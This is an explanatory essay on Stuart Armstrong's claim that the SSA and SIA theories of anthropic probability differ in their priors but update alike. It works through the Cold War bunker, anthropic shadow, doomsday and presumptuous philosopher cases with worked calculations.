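# Stuart Armstrong's claim that anthropic disputes are about priors, not updates

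## What the 2020 post says, and the two theories behind it

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, claimed that rival theories of anthropic probability start from different probabilities but respond to evidence in the same way. Anthropic probability is the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. It bears on how dangerous the Cold War was, given that humanity survived it, on how common life is in the universe, and on how many people will ever live. These questions are awkward because part of the evidence is one's own existence, and nobody can observe their own nonexistence. The rival theories give different answers even to very simple problems.

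### Priors, updates and likelihood ratios

A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. An update is the change in that probability when the person learns the evidence.

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded, and a loaded die lands on six half the time. Ann thinks there is a one in ten chance that this die is loaded, so her odds are 1 to 9. The die lands on six. That result has probability 1/2 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so it is three times as probable if the die is loaded, and this factor of three is called the likelihood ratio. Ann uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, and multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio. Her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 1/4. Ben started at even odds. He also multiplies by three and ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4.

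Ann and Ben are further apart in percentage points than before the roll, but they agree completely on how strong the six was as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) makes the general point that people who agree on how strongly each hypothesis predicts the data can trace any remaining disagreement to the probabilities they held beforehand. Armstrong thinks the anthropic theories differ in the same way Ann and Ben do.

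### SSA, SIA and the reference class

The two main theories are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person in a dark room; if it lands tails, it creates two people in separate dark rooms. Someone who knows all this wakes in the dark. SSA and SIA disagree about what probability she should give to heads.

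SSA is the principle that an observer should reason as if she were randomly selected from the actual observers in a set called her reference class. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), and notes that the same kind of assumption matters in cosmology and in the study of how intelligent life evolved. In the coin case, a random member of the class wakes in the dark whichever way the coin lands, so waking in the dark favours neither side and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The 1/2 probability of tails splits equally between the two rooms.

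SIA is the principle that she should reason as if she were a random member of all possible observers. There are three here, one on heads and two on tails, and each had the same chance of existing. She is therefore equally likely to be any of them, so the probability of heads is 1/3 and tails 2/3. In general, SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers who could be her, where a world is one complete way things might be, including how many observers exist. If tails creates a million people, SSA still gives heads a probability of 1/2, while SIA gives it about one in a million.

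A small change to the case shows how SSA depends on the reference class. Suppose that on heads the machine also creates a second person, in a lit room. Both outcomes now produce two people, but on heads only one of them is in the dark. If the woman in the dark includes everyone in her reference class, under SSA she reasons as a random member of it, who had a 1/2 chance of waking in the dark on heads and was certain to on tails. Her odds of heads to tails become 1 to 2, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. If she includes only people who wake in the dark, it stays at 1/2. Under SIA she gets 1/3 with either class. Critics of SSA emphasize that its answer depends on this choice, for which there is no agreed rule.

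### The post of 2 March 2020

Armstrong published "Anthropics over-simplified: it's about priors, not updates" on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, on 2 March 2020. He described his several earlier posts on the subject as long and somewhat technical. This one is only a few paragraphs long, and he meant it as a practical list of things that people new to anthropic reasoning could do to use it in their own papers, blog posts and discussions.

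Armstrong's advice has two rules. The first is that anthropics is about priors, not updates, because updates work the same way for all anthropic probabilities. In his example, a person hides in a bunker in 1956, unsure whether the Cold War is stable, with a 25% chance of nuclear war, or unstable, with a 75% chance. She comes out in 2020 to find there has been no war. Armstrong writes that she should multiply her odds in favour of stability by three, whatever anthropic theory she holds.

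This case is easy because someone in a bunker would presumably have survived a war, and so could have observed either outcome. She also existed in 1956 and already had a prior then. People whom the war would have killed, or who were born after the most dangerous years, are harder cases, and most of the confusion about Cold War survival concerns them. Armstrong had discussed them in earlier posts and does not return to them in this one.

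The second rule is that there is no anthropic effect between two theories that predict the same population. The example comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of life elsewhere when it could have begun in so many places. One theory is that life can evolve only in very rare conditions. Another is that some regular disaster wipes out the conditions for life before life starts. Both theories predict that Earth has the only life in the reachable universe, so anthropic reasoning favors neither.

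Armstrong adds in a footnote that someone whose reference class excludes certain beings, such as creatures that came before mammals or those without a central nervous system, needs to compare only the populations inside that class. This would matter if the disaster in the example struck later, after worms and fish had appeared on many planets. The two theories would then predict very different numbers of living things, but the same number of observers for a person whose class begins with mammals.

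In discussing this second example, Armstrong writes that there is no "anthropic update" between the two theories. The wording is loose, since the post's title denies that anthropics is about updates. He uses the term for the weight a theory may gain or lose because of its population size, which his first rule assigns to the prior. But it is also natural to call this an update, since a person who reasons by SIA can describe herself as learning something from the fact that she exists. Whether that description matters depends on what one takes as the starting point.

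In the other footnote, Armstrong warns that his points are "a bit over-simplified". He says that they suit most likely scenarios but does not list the unlikely ones.

Armstrong also does not name SSA or SIA, or derive either rule. He leaves readers of the 2020 post to work out what the rules imply for the two problems over which the theories clash most famously. One is the presumptuous philosopher, who declares a physical theory almost certainly true, without any experiment, because it implies more observers than its rival. The other is the doomsday argument, that a person's place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise think. Armstrong had discussed the doomsday argument a year earlier, in *Solving the Doomsday argument* (2019).

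### Armstrong's earlier posts

Armstrong began as a defender of SIA, and in 2009 he argued for it by changing a thought experiment in small steps. A hundred people wake in separate rooms, one with a red door and ninety-nine with blue doors, and each person should be 99% confident that her door is blue. In the next version, a coin toss determines whether the person behind the red door dies or everyone behind the blue doors does. Each person had an even chance of dying whatever the color of her door, so a survivor should still be 99% confident that hers is blue. Armstrong then moved the deaths progressively earlier, until the victims never came into existence. In that last version the coin determines whether there are ninety-nine people or one, and SIA gives the same answer of 99%. Some readers objected to a middle step, in which the survivors learn the rules only after the killing. Armstrong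 added intermediate cases to meet the objection and later marked the post as superseded.

By 2017 Armstrong was working on a different problem, which did not depend on choosing between the theories. *Anthropic reasoning isn't magic* answers dialogues whose characters conclude that survival can teach them nothing, because if the world had ended they would not be there to discuss it. Armstrong admitted that this reasoning had fooled him for a while. Its premise is true. Given that people are discussing the Cold War, the probability that humanity survived is 1, however dangerous the war was. But the question concerns a different conditional probability, that the war was dangerous given that humanity survived. A dangerous war is by definition one that humanity was less likely to survive, so by Bayes' rule survival lowers the probability that the war was dangerous. He allowed that evidence of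 near misses could raise it.

A reader restated the point with an urn. A coin toss picks Safety or Danger. If it picks Safety, a ball goes into the urn. If it picks Danger, a second toss decides whether a ball goes in or a nuclear war keeps it out. Anyone who then draws a ball should think Safety twice as likely as Danger, even though a war would have left no ball to draw.

Armstrong repeated the Cold War argument in June 2018, in *Anthropics made easy?*, after he asked seven people the question at or around an effective altruism conference and five answered wrongly. In the rest of that post he tried to build a complete method on the same basis, in which one chooses a prior somehow and then updates it on the fact that a being like oneself exists. For example, one theory might put the chance that life arises on a suitable planet at one in ten, and another at one in a thousand. If the universe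 is small enough to contain only one place like the solar system, our existence multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by a hundred. If the universe is vast, beings like us almost certainly appear somewhere under both theories, so our existence barely changes the odds.

He then applied the method to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a person wakes once if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, and her memory is wiped in between. She would wake either way, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. This is the SSA answer, and Armstrong remarked that he had once "demonstrated" it to be wrong.

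Armstrong later abandoned this method. One commenter pointed out that learning that at least one mind has certain experiences is different from learning that a randomly chosen mind has them. The two agree in the Cold War case only because, in the simplified version, either everybody dies or nobody does. Armstrong accepted part of the criticism and replied that he now thought no theory of anthropic probability worked when there are duplicates, meaning other observers whose experiences so far are indistinguishable from one's own. He marked everything after the Cold War section as obsolete and sent readers to *Anthropics and Fermi* (2018), where SSA corresponds to scoring many observers' guesses by the average and SIA to scoring them by the total. In *Anthropic probabilities* (2019), he treated the theories as correct answers to different questions.

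Over about ten years, Armstrong defended SIA, gave the SSA answer to Sleeping Beauty, and then declined to choose between the two theories. His view of Cold War survival did not change in the last three of those years, which may be why he thought it safe to present to beginners.

The closest precursor to the 2020 post dates from 17 January 2019, when Armstrong argued that anthropic updating is just normal updating. He compared the survival fallacy to a man who loses the lottery and decides that his loss is no evidence about the odds, since a version of him that had won would not be there to see himself lose. He also argued from Bayes' rule that if survival left the probability of a safe world unchanged, humanity must have been exactly as likely to survive in a safe world as in a dangerous one, which would make the words "safe" and "dangerous" meaningless. He wrote that the remaining question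 was how to set the initial probabilities, and he brought in the competing theories to address it. This is the same division between priors and updates that the 2020 post makes.

The 2019 version, however, had two conditions. Armstrong told beginners to assume a "medium sized" universe, larger than the one we can see but small enough that nobody should expect it to contain a second copy of herself, and to check that the problem involved no duplication or simulation. Under those conditions, he argued, SIA is almost the same as SSA with a narrow reference class. SSA with a wide class, such as all humans or all observers, still gave different results, and he set it aside as answering a question people seldom mean to ask. The 2020 post has neither condition, only the footnote about over-simplification, and its first rule covers every anthropic theory, including SSA with a wide reference class.

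## Why SSA and SIA can be read as different priors

Armstrong's first rule, that updates work the same way under every anthropic theory, has a short proof for SSA and SIA that uses only their definitions and some counting.

### The population factor

For any world w, let P(w) be its probability before anthropic considerations, such as 1/2 for each side of a fair coin. Let N(w) be the number of observers in w who belong to your reference class, and let n(w) be the number of those who share all of your evidence, including you if you live there.

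Under SSA, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence is n(w)/N(w), so the weight of the world is

P(w) × n(w) / N(w).

Under SIA every possible observer with your evidence counts, in proportion to the probability of her world, so the weight is

P(w) × n(w).

Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability. A world's SIA weight is always its SSA weight times its population N(w), so the SIA odds between two worlds are the SSA odds multiplied by the ratio of their populations. That ratio doesn't depend on n(w), so the two theories' odds differ by the same factor whatever you learn.

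Now suppose you learn something, and the number of people in world w who share your evidence falls from n(w) to a smaller number. The SSA and SIA weights of w are both multiplied by the share of those n(w) people who would see what you have just seen. The odds between two worlds therefore change by the ratio of their shares, which is the likelihood ratio and is the same under SSA and SIA.

In the coin-tossing case, suppose heads puts one person in room 1 and tails puts one person in each of rooms 1 and 2. A woman in the dark gives heads to tails odds of 1:1 under SSA and 1:2 under SIA. Then a light comes on and she sees that she is in room 1. She was certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had a one-half chance if it landed tails, so her odds double, to 2:1 under SSA and 1:1 under SIA. Like Ann and Ben with their die, people who hold the two theories disagree about the odds both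 before and after the light comes on, but agree on how much the room number changes them.

The proof requires the worlds to be finite, since n(w)/N(w) has no definite value when both numbers are infinite. It also requires that nobody is copied along the way, since copying would raise n(w) instead of lowering it. The reference class must include everyone who shares your evidence, and it must stay fixed. In the version with a lit room, if the woman switched her reference class halfway through from everyone to only the people who wake in the dark, her odds of heads under SSA would double without any evidence.

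### Which theory has the adjusted prior?

If someone knows only that she is a member of the reference class, everybody in the class shares her evidence, so n(w) equals N(w). Her SSA weight for each world is then P(w), and her SIA weight is P(w) × N(w). SIA can therefore be described as SSA with a prior multiplied by population. One LessWrong reader found this description needlessly roundabout because it multiplies by the population and later divides by it, when simply counting the people in one's own position gives the same result.

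In 2026 Armstrong instead considered problems without duplicates, in which at most one person in each world has your full history. In those problems n(w) is 1 or 0, so the SIA weight is P(w) for every world that contains you. Armstrong therefore treated SIA as ordinary Bayesian updating. To recover SSA, he divided the prior of each world by the number of observers in it and discarded the worlds with none. He described this as "use weird priors, get weird results," though he thought it was permissible.

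So SIA has the adjusted prior in one description, and SSA has it in the other. The two descriptions start from different amounts of knowledge, and Armstrong's idea of pre-payment connects them. When a woman learns she is in room 1, Bayes' rule makes her halve the weight of tails, because she had only a half chance of being in that room if the coin landed tails. Under SIA, she had already doubled that weight before learning her room, because the tails world has two people in it. The doubling and halving cancel, so she ends with the plain odds of the coin. In general, if you could be any of k people in a world, SIA multiplies that world's weight by k, and learning which one you are divides it by k again.

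The difference between SSA and SIA need not be called a difference in priors. *Anthropics*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same formulas with a single non-anthropic prior over worlds, and describes the theories as differing in the likelihood of your evidence. But the theories disagree only about one step, from the probabilities of worlds before anyone's existence is taken into account to the first probabilities of someone who knows that she exists. Armstrong's claim is most defensible if it means that the theories update in the same way after that step.

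In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) use a notion of prior that does not require anyone to have ever held it. They represent a rational person's beliefs at any time as the result of conditioning one set of priors on her total evidence, including evidence about who and where she is. This matters for SSA and SIA because no one has ever been aware of existing as an observer while having no idea which one. SSA and SIA fit easily into this framework as two sets of priors with the same updating rule.

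A LessWrong commenter arrived at the same reading in an argument about whether anthropic reasoning lets people learn about places too distant to affect them. He wrote that SIA dictates the prior and that "all updates are independent of anthropics". His example had three possible people, one alone in her universe and two who share another. Under SIA each has a prior of 1/3, while under SSA the lone person has 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. His opponent objected that no prior can legitimately depend on things that could not yet have influenced one's brain. The commenter replied that a prior is not an inference from anything, and that his opponent would need one too. When asked for one, the opponent gave the universe with two observers a probability of 2/3, which is the SIA answer.

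### Equal populations do not rule out an update

Armstrong's rule about populations follows from the derivation. If two worlds have the same N(w), SSA and SIA give the same odds between them. Evidence can still change those odds.

Suppose ten people wake in separate rooms. Either all ten rooms are red, or five are red and five are blue, with equal prior probability. You wake and see red. Everyone sees red in the first case and half do in the second, so your odds become 2:1 for all red. SSA and SIA both give this answer, and only in that sense is there "no anthropic effect" here.

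Dorr and Arntzenius have a similar case with a 21-room hotel. You and 20 friends have booked every room, and you cannot remember whether the brochure said that 20 of the rooms are red or only one. You pick a room at random and it is red. Your evidence is that you are in a red room, which favors the mostly red hotel by 20 to 1. If you had learned only that someone is in a red room, that would favor neither hotel, since it was bound to be true. Somebody who read Armstrong's rule as a ban on updating between equal populations would ignore the evidence that you are in a red room.

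In Armstrong's example of a lone Earth, the odds between the rare-conditions theory and the disaster theory stay at their prior value if both theories predict the same number of people on Earth, seeing the same things. But suppose the disaster would leave scars on nearby planets, and astronomers would have a 90% chance of finding scars if the disaster theory were true and a 10% chance if the rare-conditions theory were true. Finding scars would then multiply the odds of the disaster theory by nine, whichever anthropic theory the astronomers held.

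The phrase "predict the same population" is less clear when a lone Earth is a matter of luck. Suppose the rare-conditions theory gives a one in a thousand chance that life begins anywhere in the reachable universe, the disaster theory gives one in ten, and on both theories life begins on only one planet if it begins at all. SSA and SIA then agree, because every possible world with inhabitants has the same population. Given that we exist, both multiply the odds of the disaster theory by a hundred, because neither gives any weight to empty worlds. Armstrong's example works as he describes it only if both theories make a lone Earth equally probable.

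### The bunker, world by world

Chance matters more in the bunker example. Armstrong's "stable" and "unstable" hypotheses each include one world with a nuclear war and one without. The following calculation uses the definitions but does not appear in his post. Suppose the woman in the bunker finds the two hypotheses equally probable beforehand, that ten times as many observers ever live in a peaceful world as in one with a war, and that her reference class includes them all. She knows who she is in 1956, so n(w) is 1 in every world.

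| World | Prior P(w) | Observers N(w) | SSA weight | SIA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, no war | 0.375 | 10 | 0.0375 | 0.375 |
| Stable, war | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Unstable, no war | 0.125 | 10 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| Unstable, war | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In 1956 her odds of stable to unstable are 1:1 under SIA. Under SSA they are 0.1625 to 0.3875, or about 0.42:1. When she comes out in 2020 and finds no war, she rules out the two war worlds. The remaining weights give 3:1 under both theories. Armstrong's rule gives the same answer when applied to even odds.

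The two theories reach that answer by different updates, with her odds rising by a factor of three under SIA and about seven under SSA. If she held SSA and followed Armstrong's instruction to multiply by three whatever her theory, she would end up with odds of about 1.26:1, well below those SSA should give her.

This is consistent with the derivation. Peace is certain in the peaceful worlds and impossible in the others, whichever theory she holds, so the evidence affects each world in the same way. But the "stable" hypothesis is a mixture of two worlds, and the theories mix them in different proportions. Under SSA, the woman in 1956 thinks peace has a 23% chance if the Cold War is stable, instead of the 75% that the hypothesis itself gives. If it is unstable, she thinks peace has a 3% chance instead of 25%. She gives extra weight to the war worlds because they contain fewer people, which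 is the same reasoning that produces the doomsday argument. Peace therefore surprises her more and is stronger evidence for stability. Armstrong's claim about updates holds when comparing worlds, but it can fail when comparing hypotheses that involve chance.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) identifies the choice behind this difference. When a chance event affects how many people exist, a person can match her beliefs to the known chance before she learns who she is or afterwards, but not both. In the bunker example, if the Cold War was stable, someone who knew only that she was one of the observers would give peace a probability of 75% under SSA and about 97% under SIA. Once she knows that she is the woman in the bunker, she gives it 23% under SSA and 75% under SIA. Thomas thinks that beliefs should match known chances in normal situations, where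 people know who they are, and that nobody needs to worry much about the bizarre situation in which they don't. On that view, the update should be by a factor of three.

Someone who prefers SSA can also get a factor of three by choosing a narrow reference class. If she counts only people alive in 1956, all four worlds have the same population and she starts at 1:1. This choice is close to Armstrong's 2019 restriction.

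Even the agreement at 3:1 depends on the table's simplifying assumption that the two peaceful worlds have equal populations. An unstable world that reaches 2020 may well have more wars later. If the stable peaceful world will have twice as many people as the unstable one, the SIA odds in 2020 are still 3:1, but the SSA odds are 1.5:1.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from how often these have happened will systematically underestimate the kinds that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could find in their own past. For events certain to wipe out humanity, they concluded that estimates based on history deserve no confidence. If survival were really such weak evidence about past danger, anthropics would be about updates,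 contrary to Armstrong's claim.

A blogger suspected that SSA would support this conclusion, at least in a universe with one inhabited planet, but checked the arithmetic and found that it did not. In the model, the latent risk of nuclear extinction is either high or low, and a cold war has a 99% chance of killing everyone if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. A cold war may or may not happen, and all four combinations are equally probable. A billion people live before the date of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out. Before someone knows when she lives, the probability of high risk is 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA. When she learns that she lives after a cold war, the odds become 90:1 in favor of low risk under both. Her odds of low risk therefore grow by a factor of 90 under SSA and about 69 under SIA. The blogger attributed this difference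 to the priors, saying that SIA already favored low risk because low-risk worlds have more people.

Thomas reaches a similar conclusion without relying on SIA. He assumes an unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation and a known chance that life survives each eruption. Jack, who lives many generations in, can see how often eruptions have happened so far. Ćirković and colleagues had considered a case in which the chance of an eruption is one half and the chance of surviving one is 10%. A typical history with survivors then has eruptions before only one generation in eleven, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency in the record.

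That calculation predicts the record from the true chance of an eruption, but Jack has to infer the chance from the record. If he finds one eruption in eleven generations, he can compare a chance of 1/2 with a chance of 1/11. Life is about 280 times more likely to survive eleven generations if the chance is 1/11. Given that life survived, a record with a single eruption is about four times more likely if the chance is 1/2. Together, these factors give odds of about 70:1 in favor of 1/11, the rate he observed. Thomas objects that believers in the shadow concentrate on the factor of four and neglect the factor of 280.

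Thomas also asks whether it matters that Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption in Earth's past. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and she knows everything that Jack knows about Earth's history. The only evidence they cannot share is that he is Jack and she is Jill. Thomas argues that this is not evidence about volcanoes. This follows from the counting formula, because every world still under consideration contains two people who know that they are either Jack or Jill. Learning which one you are reduces that count from two to one in every such world, so the odds between worlds stay the same under both SSA and SIA, provided that the reference class includes both planets.

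Armstrong made a related argument in 2026. A traveler walks through a wood by one of two roads and learns afterwards that one of them was booby-trapped. He concludes it was the other one. He would reason the same way if one road had been blocked or painted bright pink, since he would have noticed either. If a victim saw the trap just before it killed him, he and the safe traveler would both be alive at that moment, with different observations, and both should update normally. Armstrong thinks the victim's later death cannot change what the safe traveler should believe. Otherwise, if the trap took five days to kill, the traveler might have to keep ordinary odds for five days and then suddenly change them. The argument concerns only likelihood ratios, and Armstrong acknowledged that it does not constrain the prior.

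A reader of the blogger's Cold War post found a case in which SSA and SIA give different odds. A hundred planets are all of the same type, and cold wars destroy 99 of them if the type is dangerous and 10 if it is safer. Each planet has one observer before its war, and each surviving planet has another after it. Someone who finds herself after a war has odds of about 48:1 for the safer type under SSA and 90:1 under SIA. Each hypothesis is now a single world, so both theories update by the same factor of about 48. They differ only in their prior odds, which are 1:1 under SSA and 190:101 under SIA. In the exchange that followed, the reader accepted that SSA and SIA could be seen "as equivalent updating procedures with different priors", but thought that the higher risk remaining under SSA was what people meant by the shadow. The blogger replied that those people had claimed something stronger,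 that survival was no evidence for the safer type at all.

SSA can produce that stronger result if the reference class contains only people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons and, in this simplified model, after their planet's war. Every member of the class has survived, so survival leaves the odds at 1:1. The blogger thought this class odd because it depends on the date and would also undo the doomsday argument. Another commenter, who had worked through similar cases, knew of nobody who had argued for it. Even with this class, SSA's disagreement with SIA is about the prior. The odds under SIA start at 90:1 for the safer type because 90 times as many people live after the wars, and survival does not change those odds either.

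## What becomes of the presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument

SSA and SIA give very different probabilities in these two cases because the possible populations differ so much in size, by a factor of a trillion for the presumptuous philosopher and a thousand for the doomsday argument.

### A trillion to one before the experiment

Bostrom presented the presumptuous philosopher in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the theories of everything to two. The universe is finite in both, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The ordinary evidence favors neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher who holds SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the larger theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

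The philosopher has applied SIA correctly. If the larger universe has a trillion times as many people who share our evidence, SIA multiplies the even prior odds by a trillion. Under SSA the odds stay at 1:1, because the same fraction of observers shares our evidence in both universes.

Suppose the physicists run the experiment and the result favors the smaller theory by a million to one. Someone who holds SSA ends at a million to one for the smaller theory. The philosopher's odds for the larger theory fall by the same factor, from a trillion to one to a million to one. He would need a second result of the same strength to reach even odds, and a third to become as confident in the smaller theory as the physicists were after the first.

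In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) continue the story by having the philosopher bet on such an experiment. He will pay ten thousand dollars if the theory with fewer observers wins and receive one thousand if it loses. He loses the bet, but the experiment had a one in a million chance of giving the wrong result, so he still gives the winning theory a probability of only about one in a million and accepts the same bet again. Bostrom and Ćirković think he is making a fool of himself.

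In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom concludes from cases like this that SIA should be rejected. He also considers the limiting case, in which one theory says the universe has finitely many observers and the other says infinitely many. SIA then gives the infinite theory a probability of 1, provided its probability wasn't zero to begin with, and no experiment with a finite likelihood ratio can change that. The fact that SIA and SSA agree about the strength of the experiment does little to answer this objection.

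### A thousand to one from a birth rank

The physicist Brandon Carter originated the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length. In a simplified version, either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and other dangers makes the two totals equally probable. You are roughly the 100 billionth human. The chance that a random human has that birth rank is one in 200 billion if the total is smaller and one in 200 trillion if it is larger. Learning your rank therefore favors the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Nobody knows their exact rank, but any rank below 200 billion gives the same factor.

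SSA and SIA agree on this factor. Under SSA, the odds go from 1:1 to 1,000:1 in favor of the smaller total. Under SIA, the odds start at 1,000:1 in favor of the larger total because it contains a thousand times as many people, and learning the rank makes them even. Olum (2000) shows in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the two factors cancel exactly whatever the prior. If ordinary evidence gave the smaller total a probability of 10%, SSA would raise it to about 99%, while SIA would leave it at 10%.

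| Case | Theory | Starting odds, larger to smaller | Evidence for the smaller | Final odds, larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two universes | SIA | a trillion to 1 | a million to 1 | a million to 1 |
| Two universes | SSA | 1 to 1 | a million to 1 | 1 to a million |
| Future of humanity | SIA | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Future of humanity | SSA | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

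Most people find it strange that SIA favors a larger universe and that SSA makes an early end for humanity more likely. In the doomsday argument, knowing roughly where we come in the order of human births offsets the extra weight SIA gives to a long human future. Bostrom explains that nothing offsets the weight SIA gives to the larger universe in the presumptuous philosopher case, because we don't know where we come among all the observers in the universe.

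Knowledge about aliens could remove the doomsday effect even under SSA. Bostrom imagines that you know of a million civilizations that will each have 200 billion members and a million that will each have 200 trillion, but you don't know which kind humanity is. Most people belong to large civilizations, so being human favors a large humanity by 1,000 to 1. Your early rank favors a small humanity by the same factor, so the two cancel and you return to your ordinary estimate. Armstrong's rule about equal populations gives this result immediately, because the total number of observers is the same whether humanity is small or large. Bostrom adds that only suspecting that aliens exist would not be enough. If you don't know what share of civilizations are small, your early rank is a reason to think the share is higher than you had supposed.

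### Armstrong's trillion planets

In 2026 Armstrong argued that the presumptuous philosopher's extreme confidence comes from the choice of prior. In his view, SIA favors worlds that are more likely to contain you, with your observations, rather than large populations as such. Whether those worlds have many other people depends on the prior. He illustrated this with three priors about life on a trillion planets.

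The first prior gives even odds to two possibilities, that life exists on every planet or that it exists on just one. You then find yourself on a particular planet. That planet was certain to have life if life is everywhere, but had only a one in a trillion chance if life is on a single planet. The odds move to a trillion to one for life everywhere, and the expected number of inhabited planets doubles, from half a trillion to about a trillion. Armstrong considers this prior devious because "life is everywhere" is a single possibility with a probability of one half, while the trillion possibilities that make up "life is on one planet" share the other half.

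Under the second prior, each planet has an independent 50% chance of life, so finding life on your own planet is no evidence about the others. It raises the expected number of inhabited planets from half a trillion to half a trillion plus one half.

A formula that is not in Armstrong's post shows why these results are so different. Let K be the number of inhabited planets, with the same number of people on each. Weighting every world by K changes the expected number of inhabited planets from E[K] to

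E[K²] / E[K] = E[K] + Var(K) / E[K].

SIA increases the expected value of K by the variance of K divided by its mean. The all-or-one prior has an enormous variance, so the increase is about as large as the mean. If the planets are independent, the variance is a quarter of a trillion and the mean is half a trillion, so the increase is one half. SIA greatly increases the expected population only if the population was already very uncertain under the prior.

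Armstrong's third prior compares two theories about where life arises. One predicts that life arises in conditions like Earth's, with oxygen and water, and that a million planets are inhabited. The other predicts a hundred billion inhabited planets but gives a planet like ours a smaller chance of having life. Finding ourselves on such a planet favors the first theory by roughly ten to one, which reduces the expected number of inhabited planets from about fifty billion to about ten billion. SIA lowers the expected population here because the theory with fewer inhabited planets gives a planet like ours a better chance of having life.

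Armstrong does not claim that the planets are independent. Life on Earth is evidence that stars exist, for example, which makes life elsewhere more likely. He thinks a reasonable person should spread her prior over many degrees of correlation between the two extremes. This is good advice for estimating how common life is, since nobody knows the right prior and one could easily adopt an all-or-one prior without noticing.

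### Can a different prior rescue the philosopher?

The planet examples do not answer Bostrom's case, because Bostrom stipulates the prior. His two theories are physical laws that the evidence supports equally, and each implies a definite number of observers. Armstrong can object to splitting the probability evenly between "everywhere" and "one planet", since "one planet" covers a trillion distinct possibilities that would have to share half the probability, but this objection does not apply to two equally simple laws.

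Once the prior is fixed, Armstrong's own method leads to the philosopher's conclusion. Suppose every observer has the same tiny chance of having exactly your life history, and neither universe is likely to contain that history twice. The larger universe is a trillion times more likely to contain someone with your history. Updating on that person's existence in the ordinary way moves the odds from even to a trillion to one in favor of the larger universe.

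Armstrong also argues that ordinary observations should usually overwhelm anthropic effects. Even a factor of a trillion trillion trillion is only about 120 bits of information, less than a paragraph of text contains. But most of the bits in that text would be equally probable under both physical theories, so they wouldn't change the odds between them. Only observations that the two theories predict differently could do that, and in Bostrom's story the physicists haven't made any yet.

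Olum had already tried to defend SIA by changing the prior. If a stranger asks for a dollar and promises ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he promises ten million. Your confidence in him must therefore fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum suggested that a theory that proposes a very large universe might also be improbable in proportion to its size, which would cancel the extra weight SIA gives it.

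Bostrom and Ćirković replied that simplicity in science means having few independent assumptions, and has little to do with the amount of matter or space. Cosmologists readily accept enormous universes, and many think the universe is infinite. Olum's penalty on size also doesn't change the philosopher's odds in the sequel with the bets, because the two theories there agree about the size of the universe. They differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers fill it.

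A penalty on the number of observers would avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion in both versions, but it is also exactly Armstrong's method for recovering SSA. Anyone who adopts the penalty therefore adopts SSA's probabilities, and the doomsday argument follows from those.

### Whose prior is weird?

Armstrong uses the example of a woman rowing across a lake to show what he thinks is wrong with the doomsday argument. The lake may be 200 meters, 10 kilometers or 100 kilometers wide. After 50 meters she has not reached the other side. That would be true on any of the three lakes, so she has learned nothing about the width. She would be wrong to conclude that the lake is probably the small one because on either of the others she would still be in the first 1% of her crossing.

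A defender of the doomsday argument can accept this and deny that we are like the rower, who started at the shore and knew that she would pass the 50-meter point. Suppose instead that someone had blindfolded her and put her down at a random point along the crossing. If she found herself 50 meters from the starting shore, this would favor the 200-meter lake over the 10-kilometer lake by 50 to 1, and over the 100-kilometer lake by 500 to 1. SSA treats your birth rank like her random position. Under SIA this is also true, but you were more likely to be put on a larger lake, in proportion to its width. The analogy shows which assumption the doomsday argument needs, but not that the assumption is false.

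Defenders of SSA also reject the charge that their prior is weird. Olle Häggström's *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) describes a person who holds SSA as starting with an ordinary physical prior about the world, then updating on finding herself in her particular body, place and time. On this description, SIA has the odd prior, since it favors populous worlds before anyone has observed anything. Bostrom calls this "a raw bias towards populous worlds". In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, he denies that SSA has the opposite bias. He says the doomsday argument lowers the probability of a long future only for people who know that they are early, and does not make small worlds more probable in general.

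Both sides say they use the ordinary prior, but they apply it at different points. Bostrom writes that the prior for the doomsday argument should be an empirical estimate of the threats to human survival, the same one that people who reject the argument would use. But the experts who make such estimates already know what century they live in. Someone using SSA treats their estimate as the opinion of a person who does not yet know her birth rank, then counts the rank as further evidence. Someone using SIA ends up with the experts' original estimate. Thomas identified this choice between matching the known chances before you learn who you are and matching them afterwards. His argument for matching them afterwards counts against SSA in the doomsday case. It gives much less support to the presumptuous philosopher, who does not know his rank among all observers and is not disputing a known chance.

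### Presumption under SSA

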